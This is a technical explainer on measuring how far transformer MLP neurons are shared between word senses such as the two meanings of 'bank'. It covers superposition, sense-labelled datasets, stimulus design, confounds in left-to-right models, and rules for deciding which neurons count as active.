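# Measuring the overlap of neuron activations between word senses in transformer MLP layers

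## Neurons, word senses and why their overlap is measured

The English word "bank" means a financial institution in "She paid the cheque into the bank" and the side of a river in "After the flood the canoe lay high on the bank". A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words. It processes both sentences with the same internal units, called neurons. When the model processes "bank", some neurons become active in both sentences and others in only one. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, can ask how many neurons are active in both sentences and why.

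Counting the shared neurons takes a few lines of code, but interpreting the count is harder because a neuron can be active in both sentences for different reasons. The two meanings may have something in common. The network may use one neuron for two unrelated purposes. The neuron may respond to the word "bank" whatever it means, or it may be active at almost every word and so appear in both groups by coincidence.

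### The MLP layer and its neurons

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vector for "bank" starts out the same in every sentence. Attention layers then alternate with multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, also called feed-forward layers, and each layer adds its output to the vector. This running total is called the residual stream. Attention layers move information between tokens, so some trace of "cheque" or "canoe" reaches the vector for "bank". MLP layers work on each token's vector separately. Apart from small effects of position, an MLP layer can therefore treat the two senses of "bank" differently only if attention has already added some context to the vector. MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, according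 to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*.

In the plain form of the layer, a matrix $W_1$ first projects the token's vector $x$ up to a longer one. In GPT-2, OpenAI's small model of 2019, $x$ has 768 numbers and the product $xW_1$ has 3,072, one for each neuron. A nonlinear function $\phi$ then acts on each of the 3,072 numbers separately. A second matrix $W_2$ projects the result back down to 768 numbers, which go into the residual stream. Without the bias terms, the whole layer is

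$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\phi(xW_1)\,W_2$$

The original transformer used $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$ for $\phi$, which turns every negative input into exactly zero. GPT-2 uses $\mathrm{GELU}(z)=z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. GELU is smoother and turns an input of −1 into −0.16 and −3 into −0.004.

Most recent models have a gated layer instead. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried out a family of these, and the one with the name SwiGLU caught on: PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen all adopted it, as *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) recounts. It has three weight matrices where the plain layer has two. Two of them project the vector up side by side. One of the results, the gate, passes through $\mathrm{Swish}(z)=z/(1+e^{-z})$, and the layer then multiplies the two results number by number (the sign $\odot$) before it projects down:

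$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\big(\mathrm{Swish}(xW_{\text{gate}})\odot xW_{\text{in}}\big)\,W_{\text{out}}$$

In Shazeer's tests, models using SwiGLU had a log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 1.636 on held-out text, compared with 1.677 for ReLU models with the same number of parameters. Shazeer did not explain the improvement.

A neuron is one of the hidden units between an MLP layer's up-projection and down-projection, and its activation is the number it outputs at one token. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, measure the activation after the nonlinearity, as is usual. In a gated layer, this is also after the multiplication by the gate. GPT-2 has 12 MLP layers of 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in total. LLaMA-2-70B has 80 layers of 28,672, or about 2.3 million.

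Either kind of layer is also a sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i a_i\,v_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $v_i$, the $i$-th row of the last matrix, is its output vector. After training, $v_i$ is fixed and only $a_i$ changes with the input. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, likewise describe a neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the sum with its bias terms. The output bias is the same at every token, so it does not help distinguish word senses.

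A neuron that is active at "bank" in both sentences therefore pushes the residual stream along the same line both times. In a ReLU layer the two pushes can differ only in size, but in a gated layer they can also point in opposite directions. For example, if a neuron's gate receives 2, Swish turns it into 1.76. If the other projection gives 3, the activation is 5.28. If it gives −3, the activation is −5.28, and the neuron subtracts the vector it would otherwise have added. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, stress that strong activations of both signs occur in such layers. Counting active neurons without regard to sign would treat this neuron as shared between two sentences in which it had opposite effects.

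The gate also makes it less clear when a neuron is off. If the gate input is −4 and the other projection gives 3, the neuron above has an activation of −0.22, which is small but not zero. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* that modern models mostly have gated layers and produce no strict zeros. Anyone counting active neurons therefore has to choose a threshold.

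A single word can be enough to activate a neuron. Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, drew ten neurons at random from each layer, and had graduate students look for patterns in the 25 stretches of text on which each neuron was most active. A neuron in the first layer fired on text ending in "substitutes", including a remark that for artistic reasons there could be no substitutes and a sentence cut off at "he came off the substitutes", where the next word was presumably "bench". A neuron in layer 6 fired on "base" or "bases" in military contexts. Patterns in the wording, often a shared last word, dominated layers 1 to 9, and topics became more common from layer 10 up. The students were not looking for word senses, and little can be learned about a neuron's weaker activations from its 25 strongest examples. Still, the "substitutes" neuron is the kind one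 would expect in the overlap between two senses, and the "base" neuron looks closer to one that fires for a single sense.

### Words with several senses

Linguists distinguish the word form, which is the word as written, from the word sense, which is one of its meanings. Researchers get lists of senses from a dictionary or from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, one set per sense. A word is a homonym if its senses are unrelated, as with the bank that lends money and the bank of a river, and polysemous if they are related, as with the mouth of a person and the mouth of a river. A word can be both. "Bank" is also polysemous because, in its financial sense, it can mean either the company or the building.

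A neuron that fires for both senses of "mouth" may respond to the idea of an opening. A homonym like "bank" is the cleaner test case because its two senses share no such idea. The literature uses these terms loosely. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026), the fullest study of the question so far, uses "polysemous" for any word with two or more senses, including "bank". It cites an estimate by the psycholinguists Rodd, Gaskell and Marslen-Wilson that more than 80% of frequent English words are polysemous by this broad definition.

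### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A polysemantic neuron is one that fires for several seemingly unrelated things, which need not be senses of a word, despite the term's similarity to "polysemous". *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gave the best-known example, a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images generated to activate the neuron as strongly as possible showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which is evidence against it responding to some subtle property that cats and cars share. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) described a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Calling a neuron polysemantic always involves a judgement because, as Tigges and colleagues note,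 it depends on what one counts as a single concept.

The superposition hypothesis is one explanation for the polysemanticity observed in neurons. It holds that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. The activations of a layer with $d$ neurons form a vector of $d$ numbers, and on this view a concept is a direction in that $d$-dimensional space. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states the hypothesis with $m \gg d$, where $m$ is the number of concepts the network has to store. Only $d$ directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, so the network has to use directions that are nearly perpendicular. Each concept then involves many neurons, each of which also takes part in many other concepts. This works as long as few concepts are present at once, because concepts that rarely occur together rarely interfere.

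*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in very small networks. One of them had to store five properties of its input in two dimensions. When the properties were often present together, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. Superposition appears when the properties are rare enough that some interference between them does little harm.

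A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with a small calculation. Suppose that a model has a single neuron, which is either on or off, and that the input is one of four equally common kinds, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires for A alone, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, so its average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training favours the lower loss and hence the polysemantic neuron. Researchers disagree about how much of the polysemanticity in real language models comes from superposition. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, thinks that it was the wrong explanation for the classic examples, and Linsefors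 (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it only in the residual stream.

The hypothesis also led to the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few active units, called features, from a large dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features to reproduce the activations of a 512-neuron layer while keeping total feature activity low. They found the features easier to interpret than the neurons. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) later reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

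### Why a shared neuron is ambiguous

Ait Hou and Hwa argue that a neuron can fire at "bank" in both the cheque sentence and the canoe sentence without being polysemantic. Because the sentences share a word, the neuron may be responding to the form "bank" before the network has distinguished its senses, in which case it encodes one feature rather than the two unrelated concepts of lending and riverbanks.

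Their objection can be partly tested by replacing the word, because the two readings then predict different activations. A neuron that combines the lender and riverside senses should also fire at "lender" in one sentence and at "shore" in another. A neuron that responds to the form "bank" should fire at that word in either sense and be inactive at both replacements. Real neurons won't match either pattern this cleanly. Both readings can also be true of the same neuron, since a network could combine the form "bank" with something unrelated in one neuron.

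The word that connects a neuron's different contexts can also be in its output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active in a prompt about a password-cracking program and in another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it is as polysemantic as the cat-and-car neuron. But it adds the token "John" to the residual stream in both prompts, because the program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is attributed to John.

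If many shared neurons are of this sort, counts of polysemantic neurons exaggerate how much packing occurs, and the case for tools that undo the packing is weaker than it looks. Overlap also matters in practice, because someone who edits a neuron to change how a model handles river banks may unintentionally change how it handles financial banks.

### The steps of a measurement

Studies differ in the details, but a full measurement goes through these steps:

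1. Choose the sentences: several for each sense of the word, and others with different words for comparison. In a model such as GPT-2, which processes text from left to right, the words that settle the sense must come before "bank", since nothing after it can affect the activations there.
2. Run each sentence through the model and record the activation of every MLP neuron at the target token. This is the token of the studied word, usually the last one if the model splits the word into pieces.
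3. Set a threshold that decides which neurons count as active. The neurons that pass it are the sentence's active set.
4. Compare the active sets of two sentences, for instance by the share of neurons that they have in common. One can also leave out the threshold and compare the activations themselves.
5. Correct for chance. Two active sets that each take in half of a layer will have about a quarter of the layer in common even if they are unrelated.
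6. Test whether the shared neurons do anything. One way is to replace their activations with zero or with an average; another is to copy in activations from the other sentence. Either way, the researcher then checks whether the model's predictions change.
7. Interpret the result. If the overlap disappears once "lender" and "shore" stand in for "bank", the shared neurons were probably responding to the word form. If it stays well above chance, packing becomes a serious candidate.

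## Choosing the words, the sentences and the comparison pairs

To find out whether two sentences activate the same neurons because of a word or because of its meaning, a researcher has to vary the word and the meaning separately. Ait Hou and Hwa do this with four kinds of sentence pair. In the examples below, the first sentence is always "The fisherman took his savings to the bank", and the target is always the last word.

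| Pair | Same word | Same sense | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sense | yes | yes | The widow took her cheque to the bank |
| Cross-sense | yes | no | The fisherman took his rod to the bank |
| Synonym | no | yes | The fisherman took his savings to the lender |
| Unrelated | no | no | The fisherman took his daughter to the doctor |

Suppose that the cross-sense pair has 45% of its active neurons in common (all the percentages in this paragraph are invented). That figure is hard to interpret without comparison pairs. If unrelated pairs also share 45%, the word "bank" adds no overlap, and the shared neurons are probably active at most words. If unrelated pairs share 20%, the change of sense makes hardly any difference when same-sense pairs share 47%, but a large difference when they share 80%. Synonym pairs then help to explain the overlap that remains. If synonym pairs share only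 25%, a shared meaning adds little by itself, and the word form is the likelier source of the 45%.

### Sources of sense-labelled sentences

SemCor is the usual source of natural text. In *A Semantic Concordance*, Miller, Leacock and colleagues linked the content words of the Brown Corpus, a collection of American texts from the 1960s, to their senses in WordNet. SemCor has 226,036 sense annotations in 352 documents, according to NLP-progress' *Word Sense Disambiguation*. Annotators labeled the words by hand using WordNet 1.6, and Rada Mihalcea later converted the labels to WordNet 3.0 automatically, according to Sketch Engine's *SemCor* page. SemCor gives researchers human labels and real sentences, but no control over topic, length, inflection or the word's position. Many rarer senses have only a few examples.

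Word-in-Context (WiC) comes as ready-made pairs. In *WiC*, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2018) paired example sentences from WordNet, Wiktionary and the verb database VerbNet that contain the same noun or verb. Half the pairs are same-sense and half cross-sense. Because WordNet divides meanings very finely (it has more than 40 senses of the verb "run"), they removed pairs whose senses were close neighbours in WordNet or shared one of its 44 broad categories. Human annotators agreed with the labels on 80% of the remaining pairs and on 57% of a sample of the removed ones, where guessing would give 50%. WiC has no synonym or unrelated pairs. Its test set has 1,184 different words in 1,400 pairs, which is enough for an average over words but too few pairs per word to study how a neuron behaves on any one of them.

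Some of the remaining disagreement concerns how finely to divide a word's meanings. *WiC is Not WSD* (Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two uses of "club" that both refer to an organised group. The dataset counts them as one sense, while a language model separated a social club from a decision-making body. Zhou and colleagues also built new pairs from WordNet's senses and had annotators review answers in which a model contradicted the label. The annotators judged the model correct in 76 of 140 answers when the pairs used fine-grained senses, and in 39 of 120 when they used coarser ones. These samples contained only such answers, so the share of doubtful labels in the full datasets is lower. Still, a pair labelled cross-sense that most readers would call same-sense raises the cross-sense overlap and makes neurons look less sensitive to meaning than they are.

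*Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation* (2020) introduced CoarseWSD-20, which avoids most such disputes. The dataset covers 20 nouns, each with two to five clearly different senses. Its sentences come from Wikipedia, and the page a noun links to determines its sense label. Human accuracy was at least 96% for every noun except "bass" (90%) and "club" (86%). Some of the senses are names, such as Apple the company and Java the programming language, so a comparison may pick up the difference between a name and an ordinary noun. All the text is in lower case, which removes one clue to the names but also makes it unlike most of a model's training text.

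The counts in CoarseWSD-20 are uneven. The training portion has 1,061 sentences for the financial "bank" and 46 for the river bank. For "pitcher" it has 6,403 for the baseball player and 18 for the jug. A researcher who draws pairs at random will get very few examples of the rarer sense. Zhou and colleagues made a balanced version with 1,399 same-sense and 1,399 cross-sense pairs, but "java" supplies 824 of these and "bank" 46, so a plain average over pairs gives "java" far more weight than "bank".

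Researchers can also keep WordNet's labels and merge its senses into coarser clusters. The most useful clusters for work on neurons are homonym clusters, which group related senses and separate unrelated ones. The bank as a company and the bank as a building would form one cluster, and the river bank another. Merging removes very fine distinctions and leaves more sentences for each meaning, but the result depends on the merging rule. In WIKI-PSE, a dataset that sorts everything in Wikipedia into eight broad classes, "bank" falls mainly under location, which merges the two meanings that a study of homonyms needs to separate.

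Dictionary entries provide a better rule. *RAW-C* (Trott and Bergen, 2021) counts two meanings as homonyms if Merriam-Webster and the Oxford English Dictionary list them under separate entries, and as polysemous if they share one. For example, "lamb" has one entry covering the animal and the meat, while "bat" has separate entries for the animal and the club. The two dictionaries differed on only one of the words, "drill". The rule is still imperfect, since meanings with a common origin can diverge so much that speakers no longer connect them.

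RAW-C consists of purpose-written sentences, which give the most control. For "bat" they are "He saw a fruit bat", "He saw a furry bat", "He saw a wooden bat" and "He saw a baseball bat". Each of the 112 words has four such sentences, which usually differ by a single word and keep the target's inflection and part of speech the same. Four sentences make two same-sense and four cross-sense pairs, so there are 672 pairs. Trott and Bergen also had 77 students rate how related the two uses in a pair were, from 0 to 4. The median was 4 for same-sense pairs, 2 for cross-sense pairs of polysemous words and 0 for those of homonyms. Researchers can use these ratings to check whether neuron overlap rises gradually with relatedness.

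These sentences are less realistic than ordinary text, and two per sense are too few to estimate how much a neuron's activation varies within a sense. Every sentence about bats begins with "He saw a", so part of any overlap may come from this shared opening. An unrelated pair taken from ordinary text would lack that opening and make the effect of the word look too large. "He saw a wooden chair" would be a fairer comparison.

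### How Ait Hou and Hwa selected their 407 words

Ait Hou and Hwa started with the 37,176 sentences of SemCor and found 494 nouns and verbs with at least two senses that each occur in eight or more sentences. They removed 31 verbs such as "be", "have", "make" and "take", whose many listed senses reflect grammar more than meaning. They also dropped sentences shorter than 30 characters. If a sentence contained several of the chosen words, they kept it for only one of those words, because otherwise an "unrelated" pair could have been the same sentence read at two different words. This affected 3,591 sentences.

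This left 407 words (156 nouns and 251 verbs), with 5 to 15 sentences per sense and an average of 10.3. Thirteen words, such as "brush", count twice because they occur both as a noun and as a verb.

The two senses of each word also had to have a Wu-Palmer similarity below 0.50. This score measures how far down WordNet's hierarchy of concepts two senses still share an ancestor:

$$\mathrm{sim}(s_1,s_2)=\frac{2\,d(c)}{d(s_1)+d(s_2)}$$

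Here $d$ is the depth of a concept, with the top of the hierarchy at 1, and $c$ is the deepest concept above both senses. Two senses at depth 8 score $2/16=0.125$ if $c$ is the top of the hierarchy, and $12/16=0.75$ if $c$ is at depth 6.

Ait Hou and Hwa report that their ordering of the four conditions stays the same for any limit between 0.35 and 0.65. This doesn't show that the ordering is robust, because all 407 scores fall between 0.10 and 0.22, so none of these limits excludes any words.

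Two senses can be related and still have a low score. WordNet puts "bank" the company under organisations and "bank" the building under man-made objects. These branches meet only at the top of the hierarchy, so the score is low even though the company and its building are obviously related. The score for the company and the riverside is low for the same reason. The 407 words may therefore include many polysemous ones, whose senses could share neurons because they share some meaning.

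With about ten sentences per sense, each word gives about 100 pairs for each of the three conditions (same-sense, cross-sense and unrelated), which makes 40,700 pairs per condition across all words. These pairs reuse only about 8,400 sentences, so one odd sentence appears in about ten cross-sense pairs. Ait Hou and Hwa rightly average within each word before comparing conditions.

Synonym pairs were harder to find because the synonym had to occur in at least three SemCor sentences. Only 251 words have such a synonym (coincidentally also the number of verbs), and they supply about 12,500 pairs. Synonyms exist for one sense of 172 words and for the other sense of 160, with 81 words counted in both groups. For the remaining 170 words, the synonym comparison covers only one of the two senses.

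Verbs make up 69% of the words with synonyms and 50% of those without. This matters because similarity drops more from same-sense to cross-sense pairs for nouns than for verbs. Ait Hou and Hwa compared the drop in words with and without synonyms at five layers of six models and found no significant difference. That is reassuring, but it does not test the synonym pairs, because the remaining 156 words have none.

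### Context that comes too late

Pythia, LLaMA and GPT-2 process text from left to right. In "The bank was steep" and "The bank was robbed", the model has processed the same two words when it reaches "bank", so every neuron in every layer has the same activation there and any measure of overlap is at its maximum. Someone who labelled this a cross-sense pair would conclude that no neuron distinguishes the two senses, when the model has not yet reached the words that differ.

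Natural sentences rarely begin so alike, but the problem remains whenever the words that determine the sense come after the target. It is worst for verbs because English puts the object after the verb. In "She broke the promise", the model processes "broke" before "promise". For this reason, Rivière and Trott (2025) dropped all the RAW-C verbs and kept the 504 noun pairs when they studied Pythia models in *Start Making Sense(s)*. For a later test, they rewrote verb sentences so that the disambiguating word came first, as in "The glass was broken" and "The promise was broken". Some WiC pairs have the same problem. One pair for "justify" contains "Justify the margins" and "The end justifies the means", and nothing precedes the target in the first sentence.

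The fault probably affects the main study too. Seven of Ait Hou and Hwa's nine models are left-to-right, 251 of their 407 words are verbs, and none of their selection rules requires the deciding context to come before the target. When that context comes later, cross-sense pairs look more like same-sense pairs in these models, which exaggerates the influence of the word form. This cannot fully explain their result, because BERT and ELECTRA, which use the context on both sides, also showed more similarity in cross-sense pairs than in synonym pairs. But the size of the effect in the other seven models is uncertain until someone repeats the comparison with sentences that put the deciding context before the target.

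Instead of rewording the sentence, a researcher can use a bidirectional model like BERT, or repeat the word after the sentence and read the activations at the repetition. By then the model has processed the whole sentence, but the repeated word is in an artificial position, and the model may partly be copying its first occurrence.

### Topic, form and inexact synonyms

Two sentences about a financial bank usually share a topic as well as a sense. In CoarseWSD-20, the topic is nearly enough to identify the sense. fastText, a simple classifier that averages vectors for the pieces of text in a sentence, chose the right sense 90.0% of the time, and 93.8% when it started from pre-trained vectors, compared with 66.5% for always choosing the most common sense. SemCor has the same problem, at least for nouns. *Exploring automatic word sense disambiguation with decision lists and the Web* reports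 that simple rules based on topic words alone were right for 81% of the nouns they applied to, but only 57% of the verbs.

Sentences that use "bank" in its financial sense tend to be about finance, so high overlap between them may come from neurons that respond to finance in general and would be just as active at "loan" or "account". Varying topic and sense independently addresses this problem. "The fisherman took his savings to the bank" and "The fisherman took his rod to the bank" both involve a fisherman but use different senses of "bank". A same-sense pair could combine the first sentence with one about a burglar who tunnelled into the bank.

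The form of the target word needs as much care. SemCor's labels apply to dictionary forms, so a careless selection will pair "broke" with "breaking" and treat them as the same word. If one sense occurs mostly in the plural, as river banks often do, then a difference between "bank" and "banks" will look like a difference between senses. GPT-2 also has different tokens for "Bank" at the start of a sentence and "bank" after a space. Ait Hou and Hwa draw unrelated pairs at random from the sentences of other words. If such a pair combines a noun with a verb, the overlap may be low because the parts of speech differ.

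Models split rarer words into several tokens. Ait Hou and Hwa use the last token, while Rivière and Trott average over all of them. If "riverside" splits into "river" and "side", the last token also appears in "inside" and "roadside". Synonyms are often rarer than the word they replace, so splitting can lower the overlap of synonym pairs in particular. About 22% of the pairs in WiC's test set had a target word missing from BERT's vocabulary. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) kept only WiC pairs whose target is a single GPT-2 token, which left 1,112.

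A target late in a sentence has more context before it than an early one, and the distance from the clue to the target can also matter. Rivière and Trott tested this by changing "gaseous atmosphere" to "gaseous kind of atmosphere" and by moving the clue from an adjective to a verb. In the smallest Pythia model, the attention heads (the parts of an attention layer that work in parallel) that linked the target to its clue worked poorly after such changes. A larger model had several heads that still worked well. Ait Hou and Hwa found no significant correlation between position and their measure of the word's influence.

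Synonyms are the weakest part of the design because exact ones are rare. A lender can be a person or a pawnshop, and few people would call a bank "the lender" when they go there to deposit savings. Every such difference lowers the overlap of synonym pairs and makes the word form look more important. A synonym can also have several senses, so its sentences need sense labels too.

### A checklist for a stimulus set

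- For a left-to-right model, cover everything after the target and ask someone to name the sense. Reword or drop any sentence for which they cannot.
- Look up the senses in a dictionary and report homonyms and polysemous words separately.
- Have people who have not seen the labels sort a sample of pairs into same and different meanings.
- Remove the target words and train a simple classifier on what is left. If it finds the sense easily, add cross-sense pairs that share a topic and same-sense pairs that do not.
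- Match inflection, capital letters and part of speech in all four kinds of pair.
- Prefer targets that are one token long, and state which token the activations come from if they are not.
- Keep the position of the target and its distance from the clue similar across conditions.
- Put each synonym into the original sentence and check that the meaning survives.
- Compare all four conditions on the words that have synonyms before adding the words that lack them.
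- Use equal numbers of sentences for the two senses, and average within each word before averaging over words.

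## Deciding which neurons count as active

Each layer of GPT-2 produces 3,072 activations at the target token. To turn these into a set of active neurons, a researcher must choose which number to record for each neuron and how large that number must be. These choices alone can change which pair of sentences looks more alike.

### What to record

In a gated layer, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, the gate (after Swish) and the up-projection. Recording only one of them can put neurons in the wrong order. Suppose one neuron has a gate value of 1.76 and an up-projection of 0.1, while another has 0.31 and 4. Ranking by the gate puts the first neuron ahead, although its activation is 0.18 and the other's is 1.24.

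Engineers who try to speed up language models by skipping the least important neurons face the same choice. In *Prox*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) blame such misrankings for the losses of two earlier methods, one that selected neurons by the gate and one that used the up-projection. When Liu and colleagues ranked neurons by the product and kept the top 30%, perplexity rose by less than 3% in most of the models they tested. Szatkowski and colleagues likewise found that Gemma 3 models tolerated the removal of more values from the product than from the gate or the up-projection. The gate is still worth storing for reasons related to signs.

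Even the product doesn't include the length of the neuron's output vector $v_i$. An activation of 1 on a vector of length 3 changes the residual stream more than an activation of 2 on a vector of length 1. Researchers who rank neurons can correct for this by multiplying each activation by the length of $v_i$.

Each layer should have its own set of active neurons, since the tenth neuron of layer 3 has no special connection to the tenth neuron of layer 4. Each layer should also have its own threshold. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) sets thresholds by layer because activations differ greatly in size between layers in models that do not normalise the MLP layer's output. With a single threshold for the whole model, most of the active neurons would come from the layers with the largest activations.

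The choice of token matters less than one might expect. In *NeuroPrefetcher*, Dhar, Islam and colleagues (2026) observed that about 82–85% of active neurons stay active from one token to the next during text generation. Some of that is chance, but it suggests that many of the neurons active at "bank" were already active at "the". In a left-to-right model, it is therefore useful to record the token before the target too, as a baseline for how much of the overlap between senses was there before the word appeared.

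### Why most models have no natural zero

In a ReLU layer, the obvious rule is to count a neuron as active if its activation is above zero. This threshold isn't arbitrary, because a neuron at exactly zero adds nothing to the residual stream. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of activations that are exactly zero in two models that use squared ReLU. In Nemotron-H, which has 8 billion parameters, the share averaged 92.73% and was at least 91.76% in each of 256 batches of text. In Modded-NanoGPT, a much smaller model, it rose from about 50% at the start of training to 82%, although nothing in the training objective rewarded zeros.

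GELU, which GPT-2 uses, outputs exactly zero only when its input is exactly zero. As the input falls below zero, the output drops to a minimum of about −0.17 at an input of −0.75, then rises back towards zero. Under a rule that requires an absolute activation above 0.1, a neuron at −0.17 counts as active but one at +0.05 does not, even though the second neuron had the higher input (about 0.09) and its input pattern was therefore the better match.

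Whether this is a mistake depends on the researcher's question. The neuron at −0.17 does have the larger effect on the residual stream, because it subtracts 0.17 times its output vector. But if the question is which neurons have detected something in the sentence, requiring a positive activation makes more sense in GPT-2.

That solution fails in a gated layer, where large activations can be positive or negative. For example, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that promotes "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel. Its gate opens only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its output vector. An above-zero rule would leave this neuron out of the active set at the very tokens where it promotes "John".

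A positive activation is also ambiguous, because two negative factors give a positive product. Swish has a minimum of about −0.28, at an input of −1.28. A gate value of −0.28 and an up-projection of −4 give an activation of about 1.11, and so do a gate value of 0.73 and an up-projection of 1.52. Both have the same effect on the residual stream, but the neuron is responding to different inputs. Gerstner and Schütze warn against treating Swish and GELU as essentially ReLU for this reason. They describe a type of neuron whose gate responds when the model predicts a verb, and whose other weights both read and write the word "review". When the model predicts a verb, the neuron strengthens any existing tendency to predict "review". When the model weakly predicts something else, the gate is slightly negative and the neuron weakens that tendency.

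Shabalin and Piotrowski deal with the sign by treating each gated neuron as two units, one for positive and one for negative activations. The reason is partly algebraic. When the gate input $g$ is large, Swish leaves it almost unchanged, so the activation is close to $g$ times the up-projection $u$, and

$$gu=\tfrac14\left[(u+g)^2-(u-g)^2\right]$$

With the gate open, a large positive activation needs a large $u+g$, and a large negative one needs a strongly negative $u-g$. In the residual stream, the direction for $u+g$ is the sum of the neuron's two input weight vectors, and the direction for $u-g$ is their difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that these directions are roughly perpendicular, so the positive and negative sides of a neuron respond to different things. Under this scheme, a neuron at +5.28 in one sense and −5.28 in another no longer counts as shared. The scheme does not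 separate a positive activation with an open gate from one with two negative factors, so the gate value is worth keeping.

### Threshold rules

In the table, $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ at the target token. Every rule except the above-zero rule can also be applied separately to positive and negative activations.

| Rule | Neuron $i$ is active if |
|---|---|
| Above zero | $a_i>0$ |
| Fixed cut-off | $\lvert a_i\rvert>\tau$ |
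| Top $k$ | $\lvert a_i\rvert$ is among the $k$ largest in the layer |
| Fraction of the maximum | $\lvert a_i\rvert\ge p\,\max_j\lvert a_j\rvert$ |
| Cut-off per neuron | $a_i$ is above the neuron's own 97th percentile or below its 3rd |
| Share of magnitude | $i$ is in the smallest set $S$ with $\sum_{j\in S}\lvert a_j\rvert\ge p\sum_j\lvert a_j\rvert$ |
| Preserved loss | $i$ is among the top $k$, for the smallest $k$ with $L_k\le(1+\varepsilon)L$ |
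| Firing share | it is active in more than a share $f$ of a sense's sentences |

A fixed cut-off $\tau$ is simple to apply but hard to choose. In a layer of Qwen3-8B that Liu and colleagues examined, the activations form a single sharp peak around zero, with no gap between neurons that are off and neurons that are on. *Practical activation sparsity for quantized LLMs on personal devices* (Wang, Shu and Lin, 2025) describes how TEAL chooses its cut-offs. TEAL runs about 20,000 tokens of text through the model once and sets a cut-off for each weight matrix, so that 40–50% of the values fall below it with little loss of accuracy. The cut-off then stays fixed, so the number of active neurons varies from sentence to sentence. This makes overlaps harder to compare, because larger sets share more neurons by chance.

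The top-$k$ rule gives every sentence an active set of the same size, but it counts $k$ neurons as active even when only a few respond strongly. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend a $k$ of about 50, counting the two signs separately. In GPT-2, 50 neurons would be 1.6% of a layer. Writing the rule as a percentile makes layers of different widths easier to compare.

Counting a neuron as active only if it reaches a set fraction of the sentence's maximum activation makes the result depend on one neuron. If the strongest activation doubles and nothing else changes, the cut-off also doubles, and other neurons may no longer count as active. Szatkowski and colleagues compared this rule with top $k$ and share of magnitude by removing the neurons that each rule left out. Top $k$ and share of magnitude preserved accuracy about equally well, while the fraction-of-maximum rule did worse in some settings.

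The rules so far compare neurons with one another, which favours neurons that are always strongly active. Using a separate cut-off for each neuron compares it with its own usual activity instead. The percentiles in the table come from Tigges and colleagues, who found that neurons had most of their influence when their activation was above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If the cut-offs are calculated from ordinary text, each neuron counts as active at about 6% of tokens, so neurons that are always strongly active no longer dominate the overlap.

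A percentile cut-off depends heavily on the text used to calibrate it. If a researcher calibrates only on sentences containing "bank", a neuron that responds equally to every "bank" gets a cut-off so high that it passes in only 6% of them. The neurons that respond to the word form would then almost disappear from the overlap. Cammarata objects more generally that neurons naturally differ in how often they fire, while a percentile rule forces the same rate on all of them. Cammarata would rather rely on each neuron's natural range.

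The share-of-magnitude rule adapts the size of the set to the sentence. Take a layer of five neurons and a share of 75%. If the absolute activations are 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, the first two neurons hold 12 of the total of 16 and form the active set. If they are 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2, it takes four neurons to reach 12. The share has to be lower than one might guess. Liu and colleagues found that a Laplace distribution describes the activations of their Qwen layer reasonably well, and for an exact Laplace distribution the strongest fraction $s$ of neurons holds a fraction

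$$s\,(1-\ln s)$$

of the total magnitude. The top 30% of neurons would then hold 66% of it. Asking for 90% of the magnitude would make about 59% of the layer active, which hardly singles out anything.

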